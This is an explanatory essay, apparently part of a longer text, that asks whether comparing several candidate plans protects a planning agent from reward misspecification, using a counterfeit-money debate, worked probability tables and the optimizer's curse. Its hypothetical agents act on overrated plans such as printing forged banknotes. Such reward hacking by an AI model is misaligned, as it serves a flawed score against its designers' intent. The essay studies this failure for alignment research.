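# Does evaluating several candidate plans protect an agent from reward misspecification?

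## What a planning agent does and how its score can be wrong

A planning agent chooses what to do by working out what different courses of action would lead to. People, chess programs and many systems trained with reinforcement learning are planning agents. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for its behaviour and adjusts itself to get more. Some planning agents act on the first plan they come up with. Others produce several plans, score each one and act on the one with the best score.

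Comparing several options before acting is usually good advice. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, people disagree about whether this advice holds, because the score used to compare the options may be wrong. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it that they can measure. For example, a designer who wants clean floors might reward a robot for each gram of dust it picks up. The robot can then get a high reward by emptying its bag onto the carpet and picking up the same dust again. Researchers call this gap between the reward and what the designer wanted reward misspecification. An agent trained on such a reward will rate some bad plans highly, and the question is whether comparing several plans makes it more or less likely to act on one of them.

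### The parts of a planning agent

A planning agent can be divided into four parts. A plan generator produces candidate plans, which are courses of action the agent has thought of and could carry out. A world model predicts what would happen if the agent carried out each plan. A value function gives each plan, or its predicted outcome, a numerical score. A choice rule then selects a plan. It may take the first plan generated, the first whose score clears a fixed threshold, the highest-scoring plan in a batch, or a random plan, with higher-scoring plans more likely to be drawn.

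Suppose a parent gives a teenager ten pounds for lunch and wants her to buy a nourishing meal. The teenager thinks of a sandwich shop, a supermarket salad bar and a fried-chicken counter (the generator). She imagines the queue, the price and the food at each (the world model), finds the chicken most appealing (the value function) and chooses the option that appeals most (the choice rule). If she had been hungrier, she might have walked into the sandwich shop as soon as she thought of it, without considering the chicken.

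In software, these parts can be separate. One common design uses one neural network to estimate how good a situation is, another to suggest promising actions, and a third to predict how the world will respond. The agent then runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions inside the world model and spends most of its computation on the promising ones. The agent takes the action whose predicted results score best. The boundaries between the parts are much less clear in a brain or a single large network.

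Value functions also differ in what they score. Some score the eventual consequences of a whole plan, while others score a situation or a thought directly, based on past experience. The two kinds overlap, since a person can plan for years to earn a degree that has come to matter in itself but brings no immediate pleasure.

An agent scores plans it has never tried, so its value function has to generalize from familiar cases to new ones. The online essay *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* gives the example of a person who suddenly becomes convinced that the moon is wonderful. That person will probably spend more time gazing at the moon, and might collect moon-themed trading cards. Nobody ever rewarded the person for collecting cards, but plans that involve the moon now score higher because the person likes the concept. A value function that works like this can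 score untried plans, but it can also give a bad plan a high score, such as a plan to get forged banknotes, because they resemble real ones.

### Two faults in the score

The true value of a plan is how good it is by the standard the designers intended. A plan is overrated when its score is far above its true value, which can happen for two reasons. The reward may be wrong, in which case even an agent that predicted its reward perfectly would overrate some plans. Or the reward may be exactly what the designers wanted, but the value function may estimate it badly.

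Write S(p) for the score of a plan p, R(p) for the total reward the plan would in fact earn, and T(p) for its true value, all on one scale. Then

S(p) − T(p) = [S(p) − R(p)] + [R(p) − T(p)]

S(p) − R(p) is the estimation error, which includes any mistake in the world model's predictions. R(p) − T(p) is the misspecification.

The teenager's reward is taste, but the parent wanted nourishment. Suppose she expects the fried chicken to be a 9 out of 10, but it would actually taste like a 6 and is worth only a 2 as nourishment. She overrates it by 7 points, 3 from bad estimation and 4 from the wrong reward. A few visits will teach her that the chicken tastes like a 6, but more visits won't lower her score to 2, because she learns only from the taste, which stays the same.

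Experience therefore corrects bad estimates of the reward but doesn't fix a bad reward, and it can even make her scores less accurate. Suppose she gives the doughnut stall a 3, when its doughnuts rate 9 for taste and 2 for nourishment. Her score is only 1 point too high, by accident. After she eats a doughnut, she raises the score to 9 to match the taste, and now overrates the stall by 7 points.

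Correcting a misspecified reward requires new information from someone who knows what the reward was for. The parent asks the child what she had for lunch and changes the terms of the allowance. In machine learning, a person labels an outcome as bad even though the value function scored it highly, and further training lowers the score.

Experience corrects even plain estimation errors only for plans the agent has carried out and plans that resemble them. An agent that picks high-scoring plans will find out which ones it overrated, because it tries them, but it may never try the ones it underrated. It also finds out only after carrying out a plan, which is too late if the plan did something irreversible. If developers stop training the agent on release, it learns nothing further from its mistakes.

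### The counterfeit-money exchange

An early 2023 thread on the AI Alignment Forum, an online venue for alignment research, sums up the dispute over comparing plans. It opened with the question *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to be Adversarially Robust?* A system is adversarially robust if it works properly even on inputs chosen to make it fail. The questioner understood why a public chatbot needs this, since some users try to break it, but did not see what would act as the attacker inside a system that no outsider was attacking.

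Two participants then debated this point. One, the pessimist, argued that the agent's own planning acts as the attacker. Planning is a search for plans with high scores, so it will tend to find any plans that score high by mistake along with those that deserve it, without any malice. The other, the optimist, found this account of planning strange, because people do not judge every conceivable plan and accept the one that ranks highest. They build on ways of planning that have worked for them before. The optimist was also uneasy about treating the planner as a separate part, since in a trained agent the whole system does the planning. The pessimist replied that "planner" meant only the procedure the software runs to choose its next action. The four parts described above are likewise best read as jobs that something in the agent has to do.

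The money example grew out of the optimist's remark that trying to make a million dollars is very different from trying to convince oneself that one has made it. The pessimist agreed that a planning agent has little reason to delude itself. When the agent considers doing so, its world model predicts a future in which it is deluded and has no money, and its current value function, which has not been tampered with, gives that future a low score. But counterfeiting can score well if a flaw in training makes the value function rate counterfeit money as highly as real money, or higher. The world model can be entirely accurate in this case. It predicts a room full of forged notes, and the value function gives that outcome a high score even though people wanted real dollars.

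The flaw in this example could be in the reward or in the value function. The trainers may have given reward according to a counting machine that accepts forgeries. In that case the reward is misspecified, and a successful forgery would only confirm the high score. Or perhaps they would have inspected the notes and withheld the reward for a forgery, but no forged note turned up in training. In that case the value function is wrong about a case that training didn't cover, and one rejected forgery would begin to correct it if the agent was still learning. If every note in training was genuine, the record of rewards is the same whether the machine or the inspectors checked the notes. The choice rule uses only the score, so it treats both flaws the same way.

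The optimist doubted that such an agent would end up printing counterfeit money, because two conditions would both have to hold. First, the world model would have to represent counterfeiting for the agent to plan it, while the value function failed to distinguish forged notes from genuine ones. Second, the agent would have to think of counterfeiting before honest work, since otherwise it would settle on an honest plan before considering counterfeiting. The optimist expected honest plans to come first because training had rewarded the steps that lead to real money.

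The pessimist replied to the point about blindness that a value function can give counterfeiting a high value without any understanding of it. An agent can also plan something it has never encountered, as Nikola Tesla did when he used his knowledge of electricity and magnetism to work out the three-phase motor. An agent that can think of opening a printing shop is close to thinking of printing banknotes. The pessimist had earlier given a human example. Someone who cares about saving lives may conclude that freezing people's heads, so that computers can one day simulate their minds, would save many people. The idea is absurd by the standard of reproduction, the process that shaped human feelings, because simulated people carry no genes, but people still think of it and some support it.

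The optimist objected that whatever the world model can represent about a situation should reach the value function too, and thought it odd to assume that an agent would register the forgery in one part and miss it in another. The objection is reasonable, but a value function may receive the information that a note is forged and still have no tendency to mark it down, if no reward in training ever depended on whether a note was forged.

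The pessimist said that an agent that takes the first plan it thinks of is dumb, and that a smart agent comes up with several plans and compares them.

Most people would say that comparing several plans helps an agent avoid bad ones, but the pessimist expects comparison to lead it to a bad one. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose an agent thinks first of opening a restaurant, then of taking a job as a programmer, and then of printing banknotes. The chances of ending up with a million dollars, real or forged, are 20, 60 and 90 per cent respectively, and the value function scores real and forged dollars equally. If the agent acts on its first idea, it opens a restaurant, which is a poor choice but an honest one. If it compares the first two plans, it takes the job, so comparison has helped. If it compares all three, it prints banknotes. This happens even though the value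 function doesn't rate forged dollars above real ones, because forgery is the most likely way to reach the total.

The two views disagree about whether the fault lies in the plan generator or the value function. Choosing the best of several plans gives the value function more influence over the outcome and the generator less. Similarly, someone who views five houses instead of buying the first one she sees relies more on her own judgement and less on the order of the viewings. The advice to look around assumes that her judgement is sound. Evaluating several plans helps if the generator is unreliable and the score is good, but it hurts if the generator has mostly learned to produce honest plans and the value function scores forged money the same as real money.

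Later in the thread, the optimist granted that a clever agent could think of counterfeiting and far more sophisticated schemes, and denied only that it would be much inclined to produce such plans or carry them out. So the disagreement was about which plans an agent has to compare and whether it seeks a high score when it plans, rather than about whether it compares plans at all.

### Three measures of protection

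A fair test of comparing plans uses two agents with the same plan generator, world model and value function. One acts on the first plan its generator produces, and the other scores several candidates before it chooses. Comparison protects the agent if the second agent does better, but "better" has at least three meanings, and an agent can do better in one sense but not in another.

The most direct measure is the probability of choosing an overrated plan, meaning one whose score exceeds its true value by more than a set margin. It is also the closest to the counterfeiting example. Its weakness is that an overrated plan need not be a bad one. A plan that scores 90 and is worth 70 is overrated by 20 points, but it is still better than an accurately scored plan worth 60.

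The average true value of the chosen plan avoids that problem because it measures what the designers get and does not use the score. But an agent can have a high average and still cause rare disasters. Suppose that over a hundred decisions, a cautious agent always picks plans worth 50, while a bold agent picks plans worth 60 ninety-eight times and plans worth −100 twice. The bold agent's average is 56.8, which is higher than the cautious agent's 50.

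The cautious agent's worst case, meaning the lowest true value among the plans it has any real chance of choosing, is 150 points higher than the other agent's. The average is probably the right measure for an agent that makes many small, repairable decisions. But the 2023 thread opened with a question about systems that could threaten human survival if their aims were far enough off, and for such a system the two choices worth −100 matter more than the other ninety-eight.

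## Taking the first plan, the first acceptable plan or the best of several

### The case for one more candidate

A first-plan agent acts on the first plan its generator produces, while a best-of-n agent generates n candidates and acts on the one with the highest score. If the following argument is right, the best-of-n agent can never do worse. Suppose an agent already has a plan and can think of another without extra effort. If the new plan is better, the agent can switch to it, and if it is worse, the agent can ignore it. The agent ends up with a plan at least as good as the one it had, so it should always look at one more. People reason like this when they ask a second builder for a quote.

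Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. They call a reward model perfectly accurate if it puts every pair of answers in the right order. Such a model gives its highest score to the candidate with the highest true value, so best-of-n always picks the best answer in the batch. Adding a candidate can only leave that choice unchanged or replace it with a better one.

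The proof depends only on the order of the scores. If three plans are worth 1, 2 and 3 and the value function scores them 10, 20 and 1,000, it overrates all three, the last one enormously, and the agent still picks the right plan. (Training is different. Razin and colleagues also showed that a language model can learn very slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model if the scores it gives lie too close together.)

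When the score is imperfect, the plan with the highest score may not have the highest true value. The agent compares plans only by score, so if a worse plan scores higher than the one it already has, the agent switches to the worse plan.

Imperfect scores are the normal case. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) remarks that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate verifier, meaning a program or model that checks answers, and that real verifiers rarely meet this standard. Unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code, can miss unusual inputs. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models and measured how often each one ordered two answers correctly when both came from the language model it was meant to guide. The results ranged from 59 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. (A high-quality reward model stood in for human judges as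 the standard of correctness.)

These percentages don't show whether comparing plans is a good idea. Even if a score is almost always right, it can lead an agent to a terrible plan if its few mistakes are at the top of the ranking. A score can also be wrong often and still favour better plans on average.

### A worked example

Suppose a value function overrates 1 per cent of the plans an agent generates, enough that they outscore all the others, and scores the other 99 per cent exactly right. This value function does very well on the pairwise measure. It gets the order wrong only when exactly one of the two plans is overrated, which happens in about 2 per cent of random pairs.

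Write p for the share of overrated plans. A best-of-n agent chooses an honest plan only if all n candidates are honest, which has probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance that it chooses an overrated plan is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, this is 1 per cent for the first-plan agent, 9.6 per cent for best-of-10 and 63 per cent for best-of-100.

But the agent also finds better honest plans as it compares more of them. Suppose the true values of honest plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write M(n) for the average value of the best of n honest plans. M(n) is 0 for one plan, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Let an overrated plan have a true value of −L. The average true value of the chosen plan is then

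(1 − p)^n × M(n) − [1 − (1 − p)^n] × L

| Candidates compared | Chance of choosing an overrated plan | Average true value if L = 10 | Average true value if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | −0.10 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.35 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.62 | −3.8 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.44 | −8.2 |
| 20 | 18.2% | −0.29 | −16.7 |
| 100 | 63.4% | −5.42 | −62.5 |

If an overrated plan causes a loss of 10, the agent's average result is highest when it compares five candidates, and it does better than an agent that takes the first plan until it compares eighteen. If the loss is 100, comparing even two candidates lowers the average. The second candidate adds about 0.55 to the average by improving the choice among accurately rated plans, but it also raises the chance of choosing an overrated plan by 0.99 percentage points. The two effects cancel when the loss, L, is about 56.

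Of the three measures from the previous section, comparing plans improves only the average, which stops improving once there are enough candidates. The probability of choosing an overrated plan rises with every candidate. The worst case is −L for every agent in the table, including the one that takes its first plan, because that plan has a 1 per cent chance of being overrated.

As the number of candidates grows, the average rises and then falls, because the best accurately scored plan improves more and more slowly while the risk of choosing an overrated plan keeps growing. Going from ten candidates to a hundred improves the best accurately scored plan by about one standard deviation and makes choosing an overrated plan more than six times as likely.

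The formula assumes that overrated plans are equally common in every situation the agent meets, but they may cluster. Suppose the generator produces no overrated plans in nine situations out of ten, while in the tenth they make up 10 per cent of its output. The overall share is still 1 per cent, but a best-of-100 agent now acts on an overrated plan in about 10 per cent of situations instead of 63 per cent. It is almost certain to choose one in the situations where they occur.

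*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives figures that show this kind of clustering in correct answers. On average, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on 27 per cent of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Bad plans could well cluster in the same way, which would make the 63 per cent in the table too high as an average and far too low for situations where the generator performs worst.

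### How strongly an agent selects

Choosing the best of n candidate plans can multiply the probability of any particular plan by at most n. This is because the agent can choose a plan only if it is among the candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance that the generator produces the plan in a single try. If the generator produces a particular disastrous plan once in a million tries, a best-of-100 agent has at most a one in ten thousand chance of acting on it. This limit gives no useful protection if the agent searches through a billion candidates.

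There are two common ways to measure how strongly an agent selects. The first comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He calculates the share of all possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share, so an outcome in the top 1/1,024 represents 10 bits.

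The best of n random candidates typically falls in about the top 1/n of the generator's output, so best-of-n amounts to roughly log2 n bits of optimisation. That is 1 bit for two candidates, 3.3 for ten and 6.6 for a hundred. *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post on the same subject, gives 19.9 bits for the best of a million tries. It warns that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, and that an extremely hard-to-find solution can be only slightly better than an easy one. The measure also can't reveal a flawed score, because it uses the agent's own ranking. An agent that values forged notes as highly as real ones gets as many bits for a room full of forged notes as for a room full of real ones.

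Researchers who work on language models more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a best-of-n agent, it is the average, over the plans the agent chooses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each plan has become. Many papers give its value as

log n − (n − 1)/n

where the logarithm is natural. To see where this comes from, take a plan that outscores a share u of the generator's output. It wins if one of the n candidates is that plan and the other n − 1 all score lower, so comparison makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the plans that win gives the formula. It comes to 1.4 for ten candidates and 3.6 for a hundred.

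*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper bound and can be far too high. Its derivation assumes that the generator never produces the same plan twice. The paper's counterexample is a model with only two equally likely answers, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Comparing more candidates can only raise the probability of the better answer from one half to nearly one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) obtained the same upper bound by a more general method.

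A low divergence means the agent still behaves much like its generator. Developers usually want this because they trust the original model and want to keep its abilities. But a low divergence isn't reassuring if the generator mostly produces bad plans.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n candidates beats a single fresh answer from the generator at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the agent's own score. That limit is 67 per cent for two candidates, 91 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for a hundred. So even by that score, most of this improvement comes from the first few candidates.

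### Stopping at the first acceptable plan

A first-acceptable agent sets a fixed threshold and acts on the first plan whose score passes it, much as someone who needs a flat by September might take the first one with two bedrooms and a tolerable commute. This agent might seem much safer than a best-of-n agent because it isn't trying to get the highest score.

Suppose that, in the worked example, 10 per cent of the honest plans and all of the overrated ones pass the bar. Of every 1,000 plans generated, 99 honest plans and 10 overrated plans pass. So about 9 per cent of the plans the agent acts on are overrated, close to the 9.6 per cent for best-of-10. The agent generates about nine plans on average to get one that passes, so it does nearly as much searching as best-of-10.

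The risk depends on how high the bar is. If nine honest plans in ten pass, the chance of choosing an overrated plan is 1.1 per cent, hardly more than for the first-plan agent. If only one honest plan in a hundred passes, the chance is 50 per cent. A high bar is therefore a form of selection too. An agent that insists on an outstanding plan will reject nearly every honest plan it thinks of and keep looking until it finds one that is outstanding or only scores that way.

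The first-acceptable agent has an advantage for the same amount of searching. With L = 10 and a bar that one in five honest plans passes, it looks at about five plans on average and chooses an overrated one 4.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as a best-of-5 agent. But the plans it chooses have an average true value of 0.85, against 0.62 for best-of-5.

Best-of-5 makes the very highest-scoring plans almost five times as likely, and in this example those are the overrated ones. It only doubles the chance of a plan that outscores 80 per cent of the others. Taking the first plan that passes the bar makes every passing plan about five times as likely, so a genuinely good plan gets the same boost as an overrated one.

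Dorner, Chen and colleagues studied the same comparison for questions with right and wrong answers in *ROC-n-reroll* (2025). They proved that when the verifier is imperfect, stopping at the first acceptable answer is more accurate than best-of-n for the same amount of computation. With unlimited computation, the two methods reach the same accuracy. Experiments in which Qwen and Llama language models answered school and competition mathematics problems agreed with the theory. The two agents in the worked example also end up alike, because both become certain to act on an overrated plan as the bar rises or the number of candidates grows.

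If the bar stays where it is, however, more candidates do no harm. Iyengar gives an exact formula for an agent that generates n candidates and picks at random among those its verifier accepts, which has the same chance of success as taking the first accepted one. Write a for the share of candidates that are both correct and accepted, and s for the share that are accepted, whether correct or not. The agent succeeds with probability

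(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and n does not affect it. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which rises towards 1 as n grows. If honest plans count as correct in the worked example and one in ten of them passes the bar, a/s is 0.099/0.109, or 91 per cent. The agent's chance of choosing a correct plan therefore rises towards 91 per cent as n grows but cannot exceed it.

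Iyengar shows that as n grows, the accuracy of a best-of-n agent approaches a different limit, the share of correct answers among candidates with scores in the very top range. This limit can be higher than a/s if the verifier is most reliable when it gives a high score, but it can also be lower, and in the worked example it is zero. The score needed for selection tends to rise as a best-of-n agent generates more candidates, while a first-acceptable agent's threshold stays fixed.

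When n is small, a flawed verifier may perform almost as well as a good one. Iyengar also proved a limit on how much accuracy an agent loses when it generates n candidates and picks among those the verifier accepts. Compared with using the same verifier without its false acceptances, the loss is at most n times the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, an agent with ten candidates loses at most one percentage point. Developers who test an agent with a few candidates could easily conclude that its score is fine, then run it with thousands.

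### Disappointment and harm

Comparing plans also makes the chosen plan look better than it is, even when the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and illustrated it with three options that are all worth exactly 0. Each score has a random error that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the highest score tends to pick the option with the largest upward error. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 and gets 0. The gap grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

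The last figure equals M(10) in the worked example because both are the average of the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution. In the worked example, the ten honest plans differ in value and the best is worth 1.54 on average, whereas in Smith and Winkler's case the options are all equal in value and the 1.54 is entirely error. The agent sees the same spread of scores in both cases, so it can't tell from the scores which case it is in.

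The curse doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any scores that are right on average. Let c be the option the agent chooses and b the option that is truly best, and write S for score and T for true value, as before. Then

S(c) − T(c) ≥ S(c) − T(b) ≥ S(b) − T(b)

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as c, and the second because c has the highest score. The last term averages zero, so the chosen option's score is on average at least as high as its true value.

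This gap between score and true value is disappointment. It differs from harm, which means the agent ends up with something worse than its first plan. With three equal options, the disappointment is 0.85 and the harm is zero, because every option is worth 0.

If the options differ, an agent can be disappointed and still be better off for having compared them. Suppose the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the errors are as before. The agent is disappointed by 0.54 on average, but it picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Even if all its other picks were the worst option, it would average 0.46, while an agent that took whichever option came first would average 0. If the options are 3 apart instead of 1, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the agent picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these disappointment figures in a correction to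 their paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He writes that anyone who takes the winning score at face value will be too optimistic, but that the curse "is not that the optimizer is making bad decisions".

Comparison does no harm on average if every option's error is an independent draw from the same distribution, because a better option is then at least as likely to win as a worse one. In the worked example the errors are nothing like this. The honest plans have no error and the bad ones have a huge error in their favour. An agent trained on a misspecified reward may be in this position, since the reward can be wrong about one kind of plan, such as forgery, and right about most others. (How much comparison helps also depends on how common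 very large errors are, which the next section takes up.)

An error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change which one the agent picks. If a value function scores every business plan 20 points too high, the agent still picks the right plan, but the result is 20 points worse than it expected. Smith and Winkler point out that errors often overlap in practice. Someone comparing several ways to develop an oil field may use the same estimate of the amount of oil for all of them. This overlap weakens the optimizer's curse, because the winning option is less likely to have won through an error that raised only its own score.

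When an agent plans several steps ahead, overestimated scores can cause worse choices as well as disappointment. Gelman's post discusses decision trees, which are diagrams of a series of choices and chance events. If an analyst values a tree by using the score of the best-looking option at each later choice, the total comes out too high. Suppose an agent can either accept something worth exactly 0.5 or keep open three options that are each worth 0, scored with the same errors as before. It values the second course at the highest of the three scores, which averages 0.85. It will keep the options open about two-thirds of the time and get nothing, so it will average 0.17 overall. An agent that took whichever course it thought of first would average 0.25, if each was equally likely to come to mind. Comparing the two courses does harm here, even though every basic score is right on average, because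 only the second course was valued by taking a maximum.

### Four combinations of generator and value function

An agent can have a bad generator, a bad score or both. An invented example shows how the two faults combine.

Suppose every plan is either good or bad. A sound generator produces good plans 90 per cent of the time, and a flawed one 10 per cent of the time. A sound value function scores every good plan above every bad one. A flawed one does the same, except that it scores one bad plan in ten above everything else. The table gives the chance that the agent acts on a good plan.

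| Generator | Value function | First plan | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Flawed | Sound | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| Sound | Flawed | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| Flawed | Flawed | 10% | 27% | almost 0% |

Comparing candidate plans makes up for a flawed generator if the value function is sound. The agent needs more candidates with the flawed generator, but a best-of-100 agent almost always finds a good plan with either generator. If the value function is flawed, an agent that compares enough candidates ends up acting on overrated plans. A sound generator only increases the number of candidates this takes.

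The optimist in the counterfeit-money exchange, who expected honest plans to come to mind first, described an agent with a sound generator and possibly a flawed value function. If the optimist is right, acting on the first plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time in this example. Considering a second candidate raises the success rate to 97 per cent, because the agent may be able to replace an ordinary bad plan, but each further candidate lowers the rate. The right-hand column shows the pessimist's smart agent, which compares many plans.

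If the generator and the value function are both flawed, comparing some plans still helps. The chance of a good plan rises from 10 per cent to a peak of 29 per cent at seven candidates, then falls. Most of the generator's bad plans are ordinary mistakes that the value function scores low, so comparing a few candidates weeds them out. With more candidates, the agent becomes more likely to choose one of the few bad plans that the value function overrates. An agent with a flawed value function therefore shouldn't always act on its first plan.

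Comparing plans can't help if the generator never produces a good one. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists multiplied by the chance that the agent then selects it. On the MATH problems, repeated attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually include a correct answer 98 per cent of the time, but when the system submits the most common answer, it is right only about 43 per cent of the time. Generating more answers would help this system little, because it nearly always has a correct one already but often fails to pick it.

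Developers may not know which row of the table describes their agent. The winning score rises with the number of candidates in all four rows, so a rising score is no evidence that the plans are getting better. They need to check the true value of the chosen plans, using the same number of candidates the agent will use in practice. At ten candidates, an agent with a sound generator and a flawed value function still acts on a good plan as often as it would by taking its first plan.

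## How the pattern of scoring errors decides whether more candidates help

The value functions in the worked examples scored most plans exactly right and a few disastrously wrong. A real score is usually a little wrong about every plan. To allow for this, write a plan's score as its true value plus an error:

S = T + E

The error E includes both estimation error and reward misspecification. Its typical size matters less than how large the rare errors get and which plans they affect.

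### Moderate errors on every plan

Suppose the true values of the generator's plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors follow the same distribution, independently of the true values. The scores then have variance 2 and standard deviation √2, so the highest of n scores averages √2 × M(n), where M(n) is still the average of the highest of n standard normal draws.

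True value and error enter the sum in the same way, so on average each supplies half of any given score. The average true value of the chosen plan is half of √2 × M(n), or

M(n)/√2

With ten candidates, the winning plan has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. That is only half the score, but an agent that took its first plan would average 0. With a hundred candidates, the averages are 3.55 and 1.77. M(n) keeps growing, though more and more slowly, so in this model another candidate always helps on average.

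Considering more candidates still makes the agent more likely to choose an overrated plan. A plan picked at random has a 2.3 per cent chance of an error above 2, and the highest-scoring of ten has a 13 per cent chance. But the chance of choosing a plan worth less than −1 falls from 16 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

Larger errors weaken the benefit without reversing it. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, only a tenth of a plan's score reflects its true value on average. The highest-scoring of ten plans then has an average score of 4.87 and an average true value of 0.49, which is far less than its score but still better than taking the first plan.

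### Rare, enormous errors

Extreme values are far more common when the error is heavy-tailed than when it is normally distributed. For example, if the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, one plan in a thousand has an error above 10. With standard normal errors, fewer than one plan in 10²³ does.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered an agent that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold. They proved that if the scoring errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the plans' true values, and the true values have a much thinner tail, then raising the threshold without limit brings the average true value of the accepted plans back down to the average of all the generator's plans.

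To see why, suppose one plan is worth 2, another is worth 0, and the bar is 10. The better plan needs an error of at least 8 to pass, and the other needs at least 10. With normal errors, an error above 8 is about 80 million times as likely as one above 10, so passing the bar is strong evidence that a plan is good. With the heavy-tailed errors, it is only about twice as likely, a ratio of (10/8)³. If the bar is 100, the better plan is just 6 per cent more likely to pass. As the bar rises under heavy-tailed errors, any plan needs a huge error to pass, and a good plan is hardly more likely than a bad one to get an error that large.

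The full proof divides the plans into four ranges of true value and shows that none of them can pull the average away:

- Very bad plans are rare, and they need even larger errors to pass.
- Among ordinary plans the argument above applies, so selection barely changes the mix.
- A fairly good plan could pass with a fairly large error, but under heavy tails one enormous error is much more common than two moderately large contributions.
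- A plan could be so good that it passes almost unaided, but the thin tail of the true values makes such plans too rare to matter.

Kwa and colleagues also proved the opposite result for errors with very thin tails, such as normally distributed errors. With these errors, if there is no upper limit on how good a plan can be, the average true value of accepted plans rises without limit as the score required for acceptance increases.

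Both theorems concern a bar, so they apply directly to a first-acceptable agent that raises its bar. For best-of-n, Kwa and colleagues ran simulations with up to 65,536 candidates. In all but one case, the true values had twice the spread of the errors. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising as candidates were added. They also paired each of three moderately heavy-tailed error distributions with two distributions of true value. In all six of these cases the winner's true value rose and then fell, and in five of the six the fall began somewhere between a hundred and a thousand candidates. With an extremely heavy-tailed error distribution, whose variance is infinite, comparing plans never helped noticeably.

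Keeping an agent close to its generator, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, and an agent behaves like its generator except that one time in a hundred it picks a plan that scores above 1,000. Its average score rises by about 15, while its divergence is only 0.15, less than that of an agent that compares two plans. If it instead picks a plan that scores above a million once in 100,000 times, its average score rises by the same amount with a divergence of about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, an agent can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

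Still, the agent in their theorem does no worse on average than if it had acted on its first plan, though it wastes effort comparing plans and gets a misleading score. Comparing plans does harm on average only if the errors favour worse plans.

### When bad plans get the largest errors

The features that raise a plan's score often also lower its value. For example, a builder who spends most of the budget on what the inspector looks at has less left for the foundations.

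Suppose that true values and errors are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations σ_T and σ_E. The average true value of the best of n is

M(n) × (σ_T² + ρσ_Tσ_E) / √(σ_T² + σ_E² + 2ρσ_Tσ_E)

Each candidate after the first lowers the expected true value of the highest-scoring plan when ρσ_E is below −σ_T. This requires errors that vary more than the true values and tend to be high where the true value is low. With σ_T = 1, σ_E = 2 and ρ = −0.8, the chosen plan's true value averages −0.69 with ten candidates and −1.12 with a hundred.

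Developers would probably notice a score that bad, since even a choice between two plans would go wrong more often than right. A score that works on ordinary comparisons and fails only at the top is harder to detect. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal and the score is exact except for plans worth between −1 and 1, which get normal errors with mean 0. Take the standard deviation of those errors to be 2. An exactly scored plan must be worth 8 to score 8, which almost never happens, while a plan worth nearly 1 needs only an error of about 7. So the highest scores all go to mediocre plans. (The paper says that the average true value falls to 0 as the bar rises. It should be 1, because among the noisily scored plans those worth close to 1 need the smallest errors.)

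The outcome in this example gets worse if only the plans worth less than −1, about one in six, have noisy scores and the rest are scored exactly. Comparing two plans helps, because the agent picks the better one more often than not. But as it compares more plans, the average true value of the one it picks falls towards −1, while an agent that took the first plan would average 0. The harm comes from the bad plans having more variable scores, even though no plan's score is biased and no error is heavy-tailed.

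Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why their results seem to conflict with earlier measurements. The reward models they examined seemed to have thin tails, which should make more selection safe if the errors are independent. But other researchers had found that true quality fell as selection using a reward model increased.

### A contest between two tails

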